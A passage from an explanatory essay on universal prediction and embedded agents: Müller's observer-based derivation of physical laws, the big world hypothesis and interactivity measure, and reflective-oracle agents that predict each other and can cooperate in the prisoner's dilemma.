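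### From the observer to the laws

Müller reverses the order of explanation. His theory starts without a universe. It has only an observer's state, a finite string of bits that includes the observer's memory and current observations. At each step, the state x gains a bit a with probability

P(a | x) = M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

where M is Solomonoff's predictor. In the usual theory, this is what an ideal observer should expect. For Müller it is the actual chance of what happens next, even for an insect that has no expectations. Since M depends on the choice of universal computer, he counts as predictions only those results that hold for every choice.

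He first proves that regularities tend to last. The proof covers any property that a program can check and that can always continue to hold, such as "at least 90% of the bits so far are ones". Let e_n be the chance that the property fails at the next step after holding for n steps. Some program prints an endless sequence that always has the property, and M gives this sequence a positive probability c. As in the proof for the perfect camera, it follows that the e_n add up to at most −ln c. This limit is lower for simpler properties, so a rule like Goodman's "grue", which reverses at some point, generally takes longer to become established.

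Müller's main theorem is that, for every computable probabilistic law μ, the chances P converge to those of μ with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)). When this happens, a short program that reads random bits generates the observer's later states with nearly the right probabilities. The observer's state is only the output of a larger computation. Modeling that computation is a practical way to predict the observer's later states, and Müller argues that the observer would call the computation the external world. The computation starts in a simple state and becomes more complicated, so an observer who reasoned backward would arrive at something like a Big Bang. The random bits make individual observations complex even though the laws are short, as in Hutter's first two statements.

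Müller then asks whether two observers share a world. Suppose Alice's world contains a pattern she calls Bob, and a program can read Bob's state from it. Her world's laws give probabilities for what Bob will see next, while Müller's postulate gives the probabilities from Bob's own point of view, and the two sets could differ. Because Alice's probabilities are computable, Solomonoff's convergence result implies that the two sets approach each other as Bob's state grows. The proof requires Bob to survive forever and never forget anything. While Bob's state is still short, Alice may see Bob experience things that are very unlikely from Bob's own point of view. Müller calls such a Bob a "probabilistic zombie".

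Müller acknowledges that he does not know whether the chances are certain to converge to some computable law, and that he has no version of the theory in which observers forget. For laws of 16,000 bits, the theorem guarantees a probability of only 2^(−16,000), compared with about 2^(−100) for a fair coin. Both are lower limits, but they give no reason to expect a world as rich as ours. M also already gives more weight to short programs, so Müller derives the compressibility assumption from another assumption, that chance itself favors short descriptions.

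### Agents that are smaller than their world

AIXI can consider every possible program because it has unlimited memory, but a physical agent occupies only part of its universe. In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton described the big world hypothesis in reinforcement learning, the idea that the world is always bigger than the agent. An agent smaller than its world may be unable to store the best fixed solution and may do better by continually adapting an approximate one to its current situation.

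Earlier models limited an agent's memory, computing time or energy. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead places the agent inside the world, which limits it automatically. The world is an infinite set of cells, of which only finitely many are non-blank at any time. The same local rule updates every cell, and the world as a whole can run any program. Conway's Game of Life meets both conditions. In it, a cell's next state depends on the 3 × 3 block around it, and its state after k steps depends on a block of (2k + 1)² cells.

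The agent is a finite group of cells. Some receive inputs, some hold outputs, and the rest are its memory. The world's rule updates these cells along with all the others, so the agent has no separate program. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if outside influences reach the memory only through the input cells, the rest of the world acts as an ordinary environment whose full state the agent can't see.

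A memory of n two-state cells has at most 2^n states. If its input doesn't change, it must start repeating itself within 2^n steps, though the world around it may never repeat. An agent of any given size therefore can't produce some behaviors. Yet the rule of the Game of Life takes at most a few hundred bits to state, and the starting pattern can be simple too. So the compressibility assumption can hold in a world that is too big for every agent in it.

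To measure how well an agent adapts, Lewandowski and colleagues define its interactivity over the next T steps:

I = K(future behavior) − K(future behavior | past behavior)

Behavior here includes both inputs and outputs. A row of zeros has an interactivity near zero because it is simple. So does a series of coin flips, because the past doesn't help predict the future. If the future repeats a patternless block of 1,000 bits from the past, the interactivity is about 1,000 bits. The measure resembles the information shared by two blocks of text, but it applies to a single record.

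Their theorem limits the highest interactivity that an agent of capacity C can reach:

αC − constant ≤ highest I ≤ C + constant

where α is a fraction below one. For the lower limit, the agent uses part of its capacity to store its past and part to simulate a smaller agent. It goes through the possible futures and chooses one that is complex but predictable from the stored past. The upper limit relies on the claim that an agent can't produce behavior more complex than its capacity. This is reasonable for outputs, but inputs come from outside. A world that kept repeating a patternless block of a million bits would give even a tiny agent an interactivity of about a million. The upper limit is therefore convincing only for agents that generate their own inputs.

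Because K is uncomputable, Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors instead. They compare a frozen copy of the agent's predictor with one that keeps learning, and the agent's score is the amount by which learning reduces the error. Under this score, an agent that stops learning is suboptimal. If its predictor stops changing, the score is zero by definition. If its way of choosing actions stops changing, the predictor can eventually learn everything about it, after which further learning doesn't reduce the error. This result follows from the chosen goal and doesn't prove that an agent with ordinary rewards must keep learning forever.

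In Lewandowski and colleagues' experiment, the agent saw only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. A neural network chose the actions to maximize the score over the next ten steps. Networks whose layers only multiply and add maintained a high score by producing slowly changing waves, which a simple model could predict only if it kept learning. Making these networks deeper raised the score considerably, and making them wider raised it slightly. Standard networks with nonlinear units collapsed, and their actions had no predictable structure. The researchers warn that unstable training may explain part of this difference. The networks had at most four layers, and the experiment had no outside world, so it tested methods of continual learning and not the claim that the real world is too big.

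### Worlds that contain other universal agents

A world can also fall outside Hutter's theory because of the agents in it. Suppose two AIXI agents see each other's actions and nothing else. The rules of their world are trivial, but no program can calculate what AIXI does, so neither agent's environment is computable. K(μ) is infinite for both, so Solomonoff's bound gives no guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter describe the general problem that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers.

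Game theorists say that an agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give the actual world a positive probability. This condition is hard to meet for agents that predict each other. An agent that considers all computable opponents is itself uncomputable, so it is not among the opponents that a similar agent considers.

Reflective oracles, which Kusum used for selected bits, can avoid this problem. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both could calculate the other's choice with certainty, one of them would always want to change its own. A reflective oracle can answer at random in such cases, so each agent chooses 0 half the time and correctly assigns probability 1/2 to each of the other's choices. A universal agent is then a program with access to the oracle, so other universal agents can include it in their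 mixtures. Its definition is short, so including such an agent in a world should add little to the rule complexity relative to the oracle.

Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, partly because a program that runs forever can approximate one such oracle with answers that eventually settle, so the resulting agent is easier to approximate than AIXI is known to be. But the agent still needs unlimited computing power, and they say it is unclear how it would handle self-improvement. They also discuss a more radical proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, in which the agent is only a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this proposal is useful as a theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

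In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions as well as their inputs. Each hypothesis is a complete universe, including the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. The mixture of hypotheses includes every computable universe and gives simpler ones more weight. It also includes universes with other agents of the same kind, so the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth. Their predictions therefore converge to the true probabilities, even while the other agents are still learning.

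Weighing whole universes changes what an agent expects of other agents. Suppose a universe contains two agents, each with a patternless program of a million bits. If the programs are unrelated, describing both takes two million bits. If they are identical, it takes only slightly more than one million, so the universe with identical agents starts with about 2^1,000,000 times the weight of the other. A mixture that weighed the agent and its environment separately would not account for this shorter description. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under the universal prior, an agent's way of acting always carries some information about its environment. They give AI systems built from the same base model as a practical example of similar agents.

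This can lead to cooperation where standard game theory predicts none. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose two agents each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed always gains by defecting. But suppose an agent treats its own choice as evidence of the other's, and thinks the two choices will match with probability p. It then expects 3p from cooperating and 5 − 4p from defecting, so it cooperates when p is above 5/7, or about 71%, as it is when the other agent is an exact copy and p is 1. Philosophers disagree about whether such reasoning is rational, and Meulemans and colleagues argue that it is for agents that are part of their world.

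They prove that agents of this kind come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent acts almost optimally given its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices relate to those of others. Those beliefs can be wrong about actions that nobody takes because, as with the lock, convergence covers only the history that occurs. Two agents could therefore keep defecting because each wrongly expects the other to exploit any attempt to cooperate.
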